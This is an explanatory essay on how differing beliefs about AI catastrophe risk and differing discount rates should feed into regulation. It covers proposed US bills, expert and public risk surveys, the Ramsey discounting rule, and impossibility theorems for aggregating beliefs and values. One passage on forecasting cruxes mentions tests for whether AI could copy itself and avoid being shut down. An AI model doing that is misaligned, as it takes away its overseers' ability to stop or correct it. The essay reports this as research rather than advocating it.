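# Whose beliefs and time preferences should govern collective decisions on AI risk

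## The decision, the two disagreements and a worked example

A government that regulates advanced AI acts for people who disagree about two things: how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe (here, human extinction or a disaster about as hard to reverse), and how much a benefit should count when it arrives decades from now or goes to people not yet born. Social choice theory, on the border of economics and philosophy, studies how to combine individual judgments into a collective one. The economics of discounting studies how to compare gains and losses at different dates. Both fields are older than modern AI, and economists developed much of the work on discounting with climate change and public works in mind. Both are relevant to regulating AI because the costs of a rule come early, while the harm it might prevent is uncertain, later and possibly permanent.

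### A rule that slows development

Members of the US Congress have drafted a rule of this kind. In November 2026 three members of the House, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a bill on the safety of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day). In the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs emphasized civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a more unusual provision in the discussion draft, which would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require developers to adhere to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The same power would cover the inputs to development and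 would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

Such a limit would buy time to test models and work out how to control them, but it would also delay the benefits of the faster models, in medicine for instance. Someone who thinks a catastrophe fairly likely will see the delay as a small sacrifice for protection against it, while someone who thinks it very unlikely will see a real loss with almost no benefit.

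A second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would write this weighing into law. Its July text defines acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh that risk, given the "probability and magnitude" of each. (The bill counts a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage, a threshold far below extinction.) The definition doesn't specify whose probability estimates count, or how to weigh a benefit next year against a harm in forty years. Under the July text, independent organisations holding a federal licence would propose their own methods for assessing the largest developers, and an Under Secretary of Commerce would decide whether those methods were adequate. Unless someone settles these questions beforehand,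 those organisations and the Under Secretary would end up determining which probabilities and time preferences are used.

People who disagree about a risk in private life can often act on their own beliefs, as when one household buys flood insurance and its neighbours do not. A cap on the growth of AI capabilities does not allow this, because it binds every developer it covers, and a catastrophe would reach everyone, including the people who had thought it unlikely. A weaker cap, chosen as a compromise, is still a single policy, and someone has to explain why that strength is the right one. Doing nothing is also a policy, and it is the one the least worried citizens would have picked.

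### Probability, utility and unanimity

A *subjective probability* is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something will happen. Long records of dice rolls and car accidents lead most people to similar probabilities for those events. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so two well-informed people can hold very different probabilities without either making an arithmetic error.

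*Utility* is a number for how good a person judges an outcome to be. The *expected utility* of a policy is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A policy with a 10% chance of gaining 50 units, and otherwise no effect, has an expected utility of 5. Someone who always chooses the option with the highest expected utility will prefer that policy to a certain gain of 4 units, but not to a certain gain of 6.

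Each person can use expected utility to rank policies, but this doesn't settle what society should do when those rankings differ. The most modest principle economists have proposed for social choices, the *ex ante Pareto principle*, covers only the case where people agree. If everyone, using their own beliefs and values, prefers one policy to another, then society should prefer it too. ("Ex ante" means before the event, while the outcome is still uncertain.) In *Choosing the Future*, a review of the economics of discounting, Millner and Heal (2021) write that the principle is attractive because it is non-paternalistic, leaving each person sovereign over both tastes and beliefs.

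The principle is so modest that it rarely settles anything. Almost every public project leaves someone worse off, and the principle does not apply if even one person objects. Economists have two standard ways of going further. They can write down a social welfare function, a formula for how much each person's gains and losses count, which requires comparing one person's welfare with another's. Or they can apply the Kaldor–Hicks test, which a project passes if the winners gain enough that they could, in theory, compensate the losers. Nobody has to pay the compensation, and Millner and Heal add that the necessary transfers are almost always infeasible. The test is an awkward fit for a risk of extinction, because there may be nobody left to pay or receive compensation if the policy turns out to be wrong.

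### Discounting and the Ramsey rule

A *discount factor* is the weight a person or agency gives today to one unit of benefit at a later date. The *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which that weight shrinks. At a constant rate r, with continuous compounding, the factor for a date t years away is e^(−rt). The *present value* of a stream of benefits is the sum of the benefits, each multiplied by the factor for its date. Small differences in r have large effects over long periods. For example, 100 units arriving in fifty years have a present value of about 61 at a rate of 1% and about 8 at 5%.

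There are two quite different reasons to give a later benefit less weight. One is *pure time preference*, which means counting welfare for less only because it comes later. The other has to do with income. If people in fifty years are richer than people today, an extra unit of income will do less for them, in the way that a hundred dollars matters less to a surgeon than to a student. The Ramsey rule, which takes its name from the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, puts the two together:

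discount rate = δ + η × g

Here δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how fast the value of extra income falls as people get richer. A 1% rise in income cuts the value of an extra dollar by about η percent. Over t years, growth multiplies income by e^(gt), which multiplies the value of an extra dollar by e^(−ηgt). Pure time preference multiplies that value by a further e^(−δt). The product is the discount factor e^(−(δ + ηg)t), which gives the rule's discount rate, δ + ηg. When growth is uncertain, a further term lowers the rate somewhat, because the possibility of a poor future gives a planner a reason to save.

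Millner and Heal offer a way to get a feel for η. Suppose a government moves one dollar from a person to someone with half that person's income, and part of the dollar is lost in the transfer. If the largest loss one would accept is a quarter of the dollar, η is about 0.4. If it is three quarters, η is 2. So η partly measures how much one minds inequality, which in the Ramsey rule is inequality between people now and richer people later.

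The rule can also give nearly the same discount rate to people who disagree about whether a later generation's welfare counts for less because it is later. Millner and Heal report that the British government's appraisal manual, the Green Book, reached a rate of 3.5% for the first thirty years by taking δ as 1.5%, η as 1 and growth as 2%. The economist Christian Gollier recommended nearly the same rate with no pure time preference (δ = 0), an η of 2, the same growth and a small deduction for uncertainty.

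*Cost-benefit analysis* combines all these quantities. An analyst lists the effects of a rule compared with having no rule, values each in a common unit, usually money, and multiplies the uncertain ones by their probabilities. The analyst then discounts the later effects and adds everything up. The rule passes if the total, called the net present value, is above zero. The arithmetic works with anyone's probabilities and discount rates and doesn't determine whose to use.

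The Ramsey rule is also hard to apply to human extinction from AI. Its discount rate measures the value of small changes to consumption along a path on which the economy keeps growing, and extinction would be a large change to that path. One way around this is to calculate directly in welfare, where only pure time preference remains, since η and g convert income into welfare.

### Facts and values

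Estimates of the catastrophe probability and of future growth are claims about the world. Pure time preference, the aversion to inequality in η, and any view about what people now alive owe to people who do not yet exist are judgments about what matters. Two citizens can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a rule even if they share all their values or all their factual beliefs.

The distinction between beliefs and tastes matters because a belief can be mistaken, while many people hold that a taste cannot. Millner and Heal give the example of a citizen who thinks the earth is flat. The Pareto criterion treats that belief as a legitimate input to social decisions, just like a preference for tea. "But the world is not flat", they reply, and they argue that a planner who uses the best available evidence does not override citizens in the way that one who imposes personal tastes does. If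 they are right, a government might have good reason to correct for its citizens' beliefs about AI and much less reason to correct for their impatience.

That argument is good for the shape of the earth but weaker for AI catastrophe, where nobody can check the answer in advance and a single outcome would prove little afterwards. If someone gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by a certain date and none happens, that doesn't show they were wrong. Some probabilities are still better supported than others, but a planner who claims to know better has more to prove than in the flat-earth case.

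Time preferences are not always just tastes, either. Preferring a holiday this year to one next year is a taste, but giving less weight to the welfare of someone born in 2100 is a judgment about how to treat another person. Philosophers since Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century have argued that this judgment is unfair. People who accept that argument think a social rate of pure time preference can be wrong, much as a probability can.

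Economists who reject pure time preference on moral grounds sometimes still use a small positive δ, about 0.1% a year, to account for the chance that humanity will not survive to enjoy the benefit. Millner and Heal give the example of Nicholas Stern, who led a well-known British review of climate policy. Although δ usually represents impatience, here it represents a belief about the risk of extinction. An analyst of AI risk would have to keep it separate from the catastrophe probability to avoid counting the same danger twice.

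### Three citizens and one rule

An invented example makes the two disagreements easier to follow. Its numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates of the risk from AI.

A proposed rule would slow frontier AI development and reduce welfare now by 2 units. Without the rule, a catastrophe may strike in exactly ten years, ending a flow of welfare of 1 unit a year that would otherwise have continued for ever. The rule removes this danger completely. Because the units are welfare and not money, each citizen's discount rate r reflects only pure time preference, with no allowance for growth or extinction.

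The present value of the loss depends on the discount rate. A flow of 1 unit a year for ever, discounted at rate r, is worth 1/r when it begins, which is 100 units at 1% and 20 units at 5%. The threatened flow begins in ten years, so its value today is 1/r multiplied by the ten-year discount factor, e^(−10r), which is about 0.905 at 1% and 0.607 at 5%. The result is 90.5 units at 1% and 12.1 units at 5%. Most of the gap arises because a 5% rate shrinks the value of the endless years after the tenth much faster than a 1% rate does.

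Ana, Ben and Chen accept all of this. They differ only in the probability they give to the catastrophe and in their discount rates. Each multiplies the present value by their own probability to get the expected benefit of the rule, then compares it with the cost of 2.

| Citizen | Catastrophe probability | Discount rate | Present value of the flow | Expected benefit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
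| Ana | 10% | 1% | 90.5 | 9.05 | Accepts |
| Ben | 10% | 5% | 12.1 | 1.21 | Rejects |
| Chen | 0.5% | 1% | 90.5 | 0.45 | Rejects |

The ex ante Pareto principle gives the government no guidance here, since the three do not agree. Ben and Chen both reject the rule, but they disagree with Ana about different things. Ben assigns the catastrophe the same probability as she does but cares much less about the distant future. Chen cares about the future as much as Ana does but thinks the catastrophe is twenty times less likely.

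## What surveys show about beliefs and patience

Ana and Chen's estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ by a factor of twenty. Real people often differ by more, but the published numbers are hard to compare because surveys have asked about different events and dates. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who quote odds of "doom" mean human extinction, while others use the word more broadly.

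### Researchers and forecasters

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues ran one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, with 2,778 participants. In one question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without specifying a date. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is about three times the median, so a minority must have given very high numbers. The survey had four questions of this kind, and the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, gives a median of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other.

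Survey results depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also reports a mean of 50.5% from an audience at Harvard, which answered an adapted version of the question before the event began. People who attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried about it than most, and any voluntary survey has a milder form of the same problem.

The best recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe its standing panel of 339 experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The experts forecast alongside members of the public and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. Across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half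 came from each expert's own uncertainty.

In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert estimate was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The estimates depended heavily on the speed of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median for 2100 is 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Two experts could therefore agree on the risk in each scenario but report very different overall probabilities because they expect different scenarios. The gap between the two medians is relevant to capping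 the growth of AI capabilities, though a world where progress is slow without intervention may differ from one where a regulator has slowed it.

Estimates depend even more on the size of the event. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. That death toll is close to the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, so a regulator applying the bill's definition of a catastrophic risk would use very different probabilities from one worried about extinction.

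Superforecasters have been much less worried than AI experts about the largest disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament that brought the two groups together from June to October 2022. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports that the median estimate of the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

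AI models now make such forecasts too. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 models from 33 developers the question from the 2023 survey. The middle 90% of the answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among human experts. The Forecasting Research Institute takes the median of four leading models' forecasts. Close agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they learned from much of the same text and may share its errors.

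| Who | When | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 5% |
| Four leading AI models | September 2026 | AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of people by 2100 | 12.3% |
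| 241 AI models | 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% |

Nobody can yet score these forecasts, but people have begun to score forecasts of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This counts somewhat against the superforecasters' low risk estimates, because the expert panel links faster progress to higher risk. It doesn't show who is right about what happens once very capable systems exist.

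### Company staff and the public

Several people who build these systems have put the odds of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that the researcher gave this estimate in September 2026, after a colleague resigned over similar concerns. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance at 10% or more and called it "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. These people chose to speak up, and their colleagues may hold quite different views.

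*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) uses a proper sample of Anthropic's staff to study a related question, how their expectations of AI differ from those of US adults. A Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, surveyed in August 2026. About 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of the public. Over half of staff expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, against 5% of US workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups seem to reason similarly about the labour market but start from different beliefs about what AI will be able to do.

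In the same study, Sacher and colleagues used an economic model to convert each person's answers into a growth rate for US output in 2030. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff, according to the Korean summary. If such growth lasted and consumption grew as fast, the Ramsey rule with η at 1 would set the two groups' discount rates almost 12 percentage points apart, even if they were equally patient. An analyst who saw only the discount rates might mistake the gap for a difference in patience.

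In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). About 63% thought humans were somewhat or very likely to lose control of AI. In a September 2026 poll, about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

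None of these answers is a probability, since "somewhat likely" might mean 15% to one person and 60% to another. When members of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had to give a number, their median for the event killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion was 35%, well below the experts' 62%. It would be odd for most people to think the destruction of humanity more likely than not while giving a far smaller disaster about one chance in three, so the poll answers probably express worry more than a forecast.

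Survey answers may still be a fair guide to which policies people want. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports on another poll from September 2026, which found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers also favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

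### An attempt to close the gap

After the 2022 tournament, its organisers wondered whether the two sides had not engaged with each other properly. In April and May 2023 they ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The study, reported in Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, had 22 participants. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were all experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The researchers picked the participants because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups is weak evidence of how far apart experts are in general.

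Participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

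Their main task was to find *cruxes*, questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%. This person thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening, and would lower their estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by their chances, the two estimates average 25%, as they must if the person's beliefs are consistent. The question is useful because the two estimates are far apart. Even so, a question this good is only 5–10% as informative as learning for certain whether AI will cause the catastrophe.

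One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would shift their views. Years of progress without such a result would have reassured the concerned group. For a typical pair with one person from each side, learning the answer would be expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the disagreement would remain after any evidence they expected to see this decade.

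By the end, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of that small movement had little to do with the discussions. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public were paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they still disagreed. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

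Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond that, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought first of what had happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

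The two sides also disagreed less about policy than the gap between their risk estimates implies. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying.

### Where the arguments part

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement about AI risk in long-form interviews, without bringing anyone together. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and they revised it in September 2026. They used transcripts of the Lex Fridman podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models independently broke each guest's views on AI risk into conclusions and supporting premises, and a third compared their work and settled the final version. The models also added unstated premises that a speaker's argument needed.

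Every premise was classified as a fact about the present, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment. The models then paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that 7,526 of 9,182 pairs had incompatible conclusions. They searched each of these pairs for "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

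| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluation | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions make up the small remainder. The second column shows the shares expected if every type of premise were equally contentious. Guests disagreed about forecasts more than twice as often as expected, and about values less often. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

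The reliability of these shares depends on how accurately the models extracted the arguments. Two doctoral students checked 200 extracted chains of reasoning from 30 summaries, and both accepted 196 of them without reservation. An earlier version of the method had done worse, missing some arguments that the students found. The students did not check how the models later matched and classified the disagreements. Podcast guests are also an unusual group, and the arguments they give in an interview may not be the ones that convinced them.

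A bigger limitation for anyone writing a rule is that the guests mostly discussed how dangerous AI is, not how much to give up to make it safer. Two people can agree that extinction would be terrible without revealing how much weight they give to people born in 2200. Values seem to matter more when the conversation turns to action. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs but disagree about what to do, and Koçak and colleagues trace that disagreement to two causal questions and two evaluative ones. The low share of evaluations in the table is therefore weak evidence that values would matter little in a dispute about capping capabilities.

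### How patient people are

The best-known survey of experts on discounting is *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), in which Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman and colleagues questioned more than 200 economists about long-term public projects. The economists recommended discount rates from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2%, and more than three-quarters found 2% acceptable. For pure time preference alone, the median was 0.5%, the mean 1.1% and the most common answer zero. Most did not use the simple Ramsey rule to reach their overall rate, so one cannot infer their patience from the rate they recommend.

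Frikk Nesje, Drupp and colleagues later put similar questions to philosophers. Their main finding is the title of their 2023 paper, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. This agreement is useful to a climate negotiator but may not carry over to AI. People who choose the same discount rate for different reasons could disagree about extinction, where pure time preference is the only part of the rate that still applies.

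In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Armin Falk and colleagues (2018) measured patience among about 80,000 members of the public in 76 countries, partly by asking them to choose between money now and more money in a year. Patience varied more within countries than between them. The answers describe how people manage their own money over a short period, which is a different matter from how they think a government should treat later generations.

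Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney drew on surveys of 3,000 American households in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994). The median respondent treated saving six people in 25 years, or 45 people in 100 years, as equal to saving one today. Those answers imply yearly discount rates of about 7% and 4%, far above the median economist's pure time preference. But no single number can represent the public's patience towards people not yet born, because the results depend heavily on how researchers put the question. Shane Frederick found this in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference* (2003), where some ways of asking produced little or no discounting of future lives.

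### Comparing the two spreads

The concerned group's 20% is about 167 times the sceptics' 0.12%. In the running example, cutting the discount rate from 5% to 1% multiplies the value of the threatened future by only about 7.5, from 12.1 units to 90.5. The rule costs 2 units. If each probability below referred to the catastrophe in the example, the rule's expected benefit would be as follows.

| Catastrophe probability | Expected benefit at 1% | Expected benefit at 5% |
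|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (sceptics) | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 5% (AI researchers) | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| 10% (Ana and Ben) | 9.0 | 1.2 |
| 20% (concerned group) | 18.1 | 2.4 |

The choice between the two discount rates changes the verdict only for people who put the risk between about 2.2% and 16.5%. The 2023 survey's median falls in that range.

The factor of 7.5 also depends on the two rates chosen. Disagreement about patience looks small compared with disagreement about probability only if nobody's rate is close to zero. At a rate of 0.05%, the future in the example is worth about 1,990 units, roughly 164 times its value at 5%, and even someone who gave the catastrophe a probability of 0.12% would accept the rule. The most common answer among the economists Drupp surveyed was a rate of zero, at which an endless flow of welfare has no finite value.

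The two kinds of disagreement also overlap on timing. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, the concerned group's median probability was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the thousand years. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. At a discount rate of 1%, a loss that begins 405 years later counts for about 1/57 as much. For someone who doesn't discount, the two groups' views of the next thousand years are fairly close.

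None of these studies pairs catastrophe probabilities with discount rates for the same people, so they can't show whether the people most worried about AI are also the most patient. Under the example's discount rates, if the person who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% discounts at 1% and the person who puts it at 0.12% discounts at 5%, their estimates of the rule's benefit differ by a factor of more than 1,200, compared with about 22 if they swap discount rates.

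## Why one social belief cannot respect everyone's preferences

If a government faced with estimates this far apart averages its citizens' probabilities and values and then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, it can end up with a policy that every citizen rejects. No cleverer way of merging the probabilities and values fully removes this problem.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that gives one of the main arguments for adding up people's welfare. As described in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004), the theorem assumes that each person ranks risky options by expected utility, and so does society. It also assumes that if everyone is indifferent between two options, society is too. Society's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones. The theorem does not determine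 the weights, so anyone who uses it still has to decide how much each person counts.

The options in Harsanyi's model are lotteries with known odds. Gilboa and colleagues point out that people in this model can disagree about what they want but not about what is likely to happen.

In a hypothetical example, a government must choose between deploying a powerful AI system and keeping the status quo, which everyone values at 0. Deployment ends in either success or catastrophe. Dana values success at 10 and catastrophe at −100. Emil expects less from AI and values success at 0.5 and catastrophe at −60.

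Suppose first that Dana and Emil both give catastrophe a probability of 5.5%. Dana's expected utility from deployment is 0.945 × 10 − 0.055 × 100, or 3.95. Emil's is −2.83, and the average of the two is 0.56. A government that first averages their values, to 5.25 without a catastrophe and −80 with one, and then applies the 5.5% also gets 0.56. The order makes no difference because the same probability multiplies both people's values. The government deploys, which Dana supports and Emil opposes.

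### Two refusals that average to a yes

Now let Dana and Emil have different probabilities.

| | Catastrophe probability | Value of success | Value of catastrophe | Expected utility of deploying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 10% | 10 | −100 | −1 |
| Emil | 1% | 0.5 | −60 | −0.105 |
| Society (averages) | 5.5% | 5.25 | −80 | +0.56 |

Dana would greatly value the benefits of an AI system but thinks it is too dangerous. Emil thinks it is fairly safe but sees little to gain from it. Both oppose deploying it, but a society that averages their beliefs and values deploys it anyway.

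The average of their two expected utilities is −0.55, which is 1.11 lower than society's figure. That gap is exactly a quarter of the product of two differences between Dana and Emil. Their probabilities differ by 9 points. Dana places catastrophe 110 units below success, while Emil places it 60.5 units below, a difference of 49.5. If they agreed on either, the gap would be zero.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa noticed in 1968 that averaging could reverse a unanimous choice in this way. Gilboa and colleagues report that he thought the decision should follow the averages rather than the experts' unanimous choice.

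A government could avoid this result by setting its official probability closer to Dana's. With the same averaged values, it would refuse to deploy if that probability were above about 6.2%. But the same conflict would then appear over some other policy.

### The impossibility theorems

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, studied procedures that form a group's probabilities only from its members' probabilities, and its values only from their values. They required a procedure to adopt any belief that all members shared and to make Pareto optimal choices, which means that no other available policy would be better for some members and worse for none, judged by each member's own beliefs and values. The only procedures that met both requirements took the group's beliefs from a single fixed member.

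The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, did not require society to merge beliefs and values separately. Mongin took one group of people, with whatever preferences they happen to have, and asked whether any acceptable social ranking exists for them. When people differ enough in both beliefs and values, these four premises cannot all hold:

1. Each person maximises expected utility, using their own probabilities and values.
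2. Society also maximises expected utility, using one set of probabilities and one set of values.
3. If everyone prefers one policy to another, society does too (the ex ante Pareto principle).
4. Nobody is a dictator, whose probabilities and values are always society's.

Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives the exact conditions for this conflict in a group of two. The two people's probabilities must differ, and neither person's utility function can be a rescaled copy of the other's or of the other's negative. (Rescaling means multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding a constant, which doesn't change the person's choices.) The differences can be tiny, but then society will overrule both people only in close cases, because the gap in the averaging example shrinks as either disagreement shrinks.

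A slightly stronger unanimity principle rules out even dictatorship. It requires society to prefer a policy that somebody prefers and nobody opposes. If Dana is the dictator and is indifferent between two policies, society is indifferent too, even when Emil prefers one of them, which violates the principle.

### A sketch of the proof

The proof for two people needs only a little algebra. Suppose the system is either safe or dangerous, and let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the probabilities that Dana, Emil and society give to "dangerous". Let u₁, u₂ and u₀ be their utilities for outcomes, where the status quo has utility 0 for all three. The theorem covers every conceivable policy, including odd ones that would bring success only if the system were dangerous.

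Harsanyi's reasoning still applies to whole policies. Society's expected utility must be a weighted sum of Dana's and Emil's, each calculated with that person's own probabilities. The weights, a and b, cannot be negative. If society's ranking did not take this form, there would be two policies that Dana and Emil each considered equally good but society ranked differently. A slight improvement to the lower-ranked policy would make both people prefer it while society still ranked it lower, which would violate the Pareto principle.

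Take policies that lead to the same outcome whether the system is safe or dangerous. The probabilities drop out, which leaves

u₀ = a × u₁ + b × u₂

Then take policies that keep the status quo if the system is safe and lead to some other outcome if it is dangerous. Only the "dangerous" terms remain:

p₀ × u₀ = a × p₁ × u₁ + b × p₂ × u₂

Putting the first equation into the second gives

a(p₀ − p₁) × u₁ + b(p₀ − p₂) × u₂ = 0

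This must hold for every outcome. Write x for a(p₀ − p₁) and y for b(p₀ − p₂). For success, 10x + 0.5y = 0, so y = −20x. For catastrophe, −100x − 60y = 0. Substituting −20x for y gives 1,100x = 0, so x and y are both zero.

If x is zero, either Dana has no weight or society uses her probability. The same goes for y and Emil. Society can't use both 10% and 1%, so either Dana or Emil has no weight. If Emil has no weight, the first equation makes society's values a rescaled copy of Dana's, and she is the dictator.

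### How much people must differ

The last step of the proof fails if Dana and Emil have the same values. That is the position of Ana and Chen in the running example, who both discount at 1% but put the catastrophe at 10% and 0.5%. A government could use the average, 5.25%, and get an expected benefit of 4.75 from a rule that costs 2. Chen would object, but no average of their probabilities could lead the government to a choice they both opposed. Ben, with a discount rate of 5%, does not share their values, so the theorem applies to Ben and Chen. (Different discount rates cause a related problem even among people who share all their beliefs.)

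The conditions are harder to meet with three or more people. Mongin shows that society must copy one person's probabilities if the utility functions are "affinely independent", meaning that for each person there are two options between which only that person has a preference. Society must copy one person's values if the beliefs are linearly independent, meaning that nobody's probabilities are a weighted combination of other people's. If both conditions hold, society must copy the same person's probabilities and values.

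With only three possible outcomes, no more than two people can meet the condition on utilities, so larger groups may be able to avoid the problem. Suppose Fay joins Dana and Emil. She puts catastrophe at 4% and values success at 48 and catastrophe at −260. A society that uses a probability of 5% and adds up all three people's values will then never overrule a preference that all three share. Fay's numbers were chosen to make this work. If society used 7% instead, it would have to give the three people different weights, so it could not set its probability and its weights independently.

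Real policies have far more than three outcomes, because they affect people separately through their jobs, bills and health. If people care about some things that happen only to them, and nobody else cares about those things, large groups can meet the condition on utilities too.

### Letting one person decide

Accepting a dictator preserves the Pareto principle, because whenever everyone agrees, the dictator agrees too. A law could create such a dictator by requiring a regulator to use one named official's probabilities and values for every decision. But collective decisions would then follow that official's preferences in every dispute, even when the official had almost nothing at stake and everyone else had a great deal.

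The theorem also rules out the more attractive arrangement of taking probabilities from the best forecaster and values from the public, because the dictator must supply both. Suppose Emil is the better forecaster and Dana's values are typical of the public. With his probability of 1% and her values, deployment has an expected utility of 8.9, so society would deploy even though both of them would refuse.

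Many people would still want a government to use the best available probability. They can defend this by rejecting the Pareto principle in cases where people agree only because some of them are mistaken.

### Adding up expected utilities

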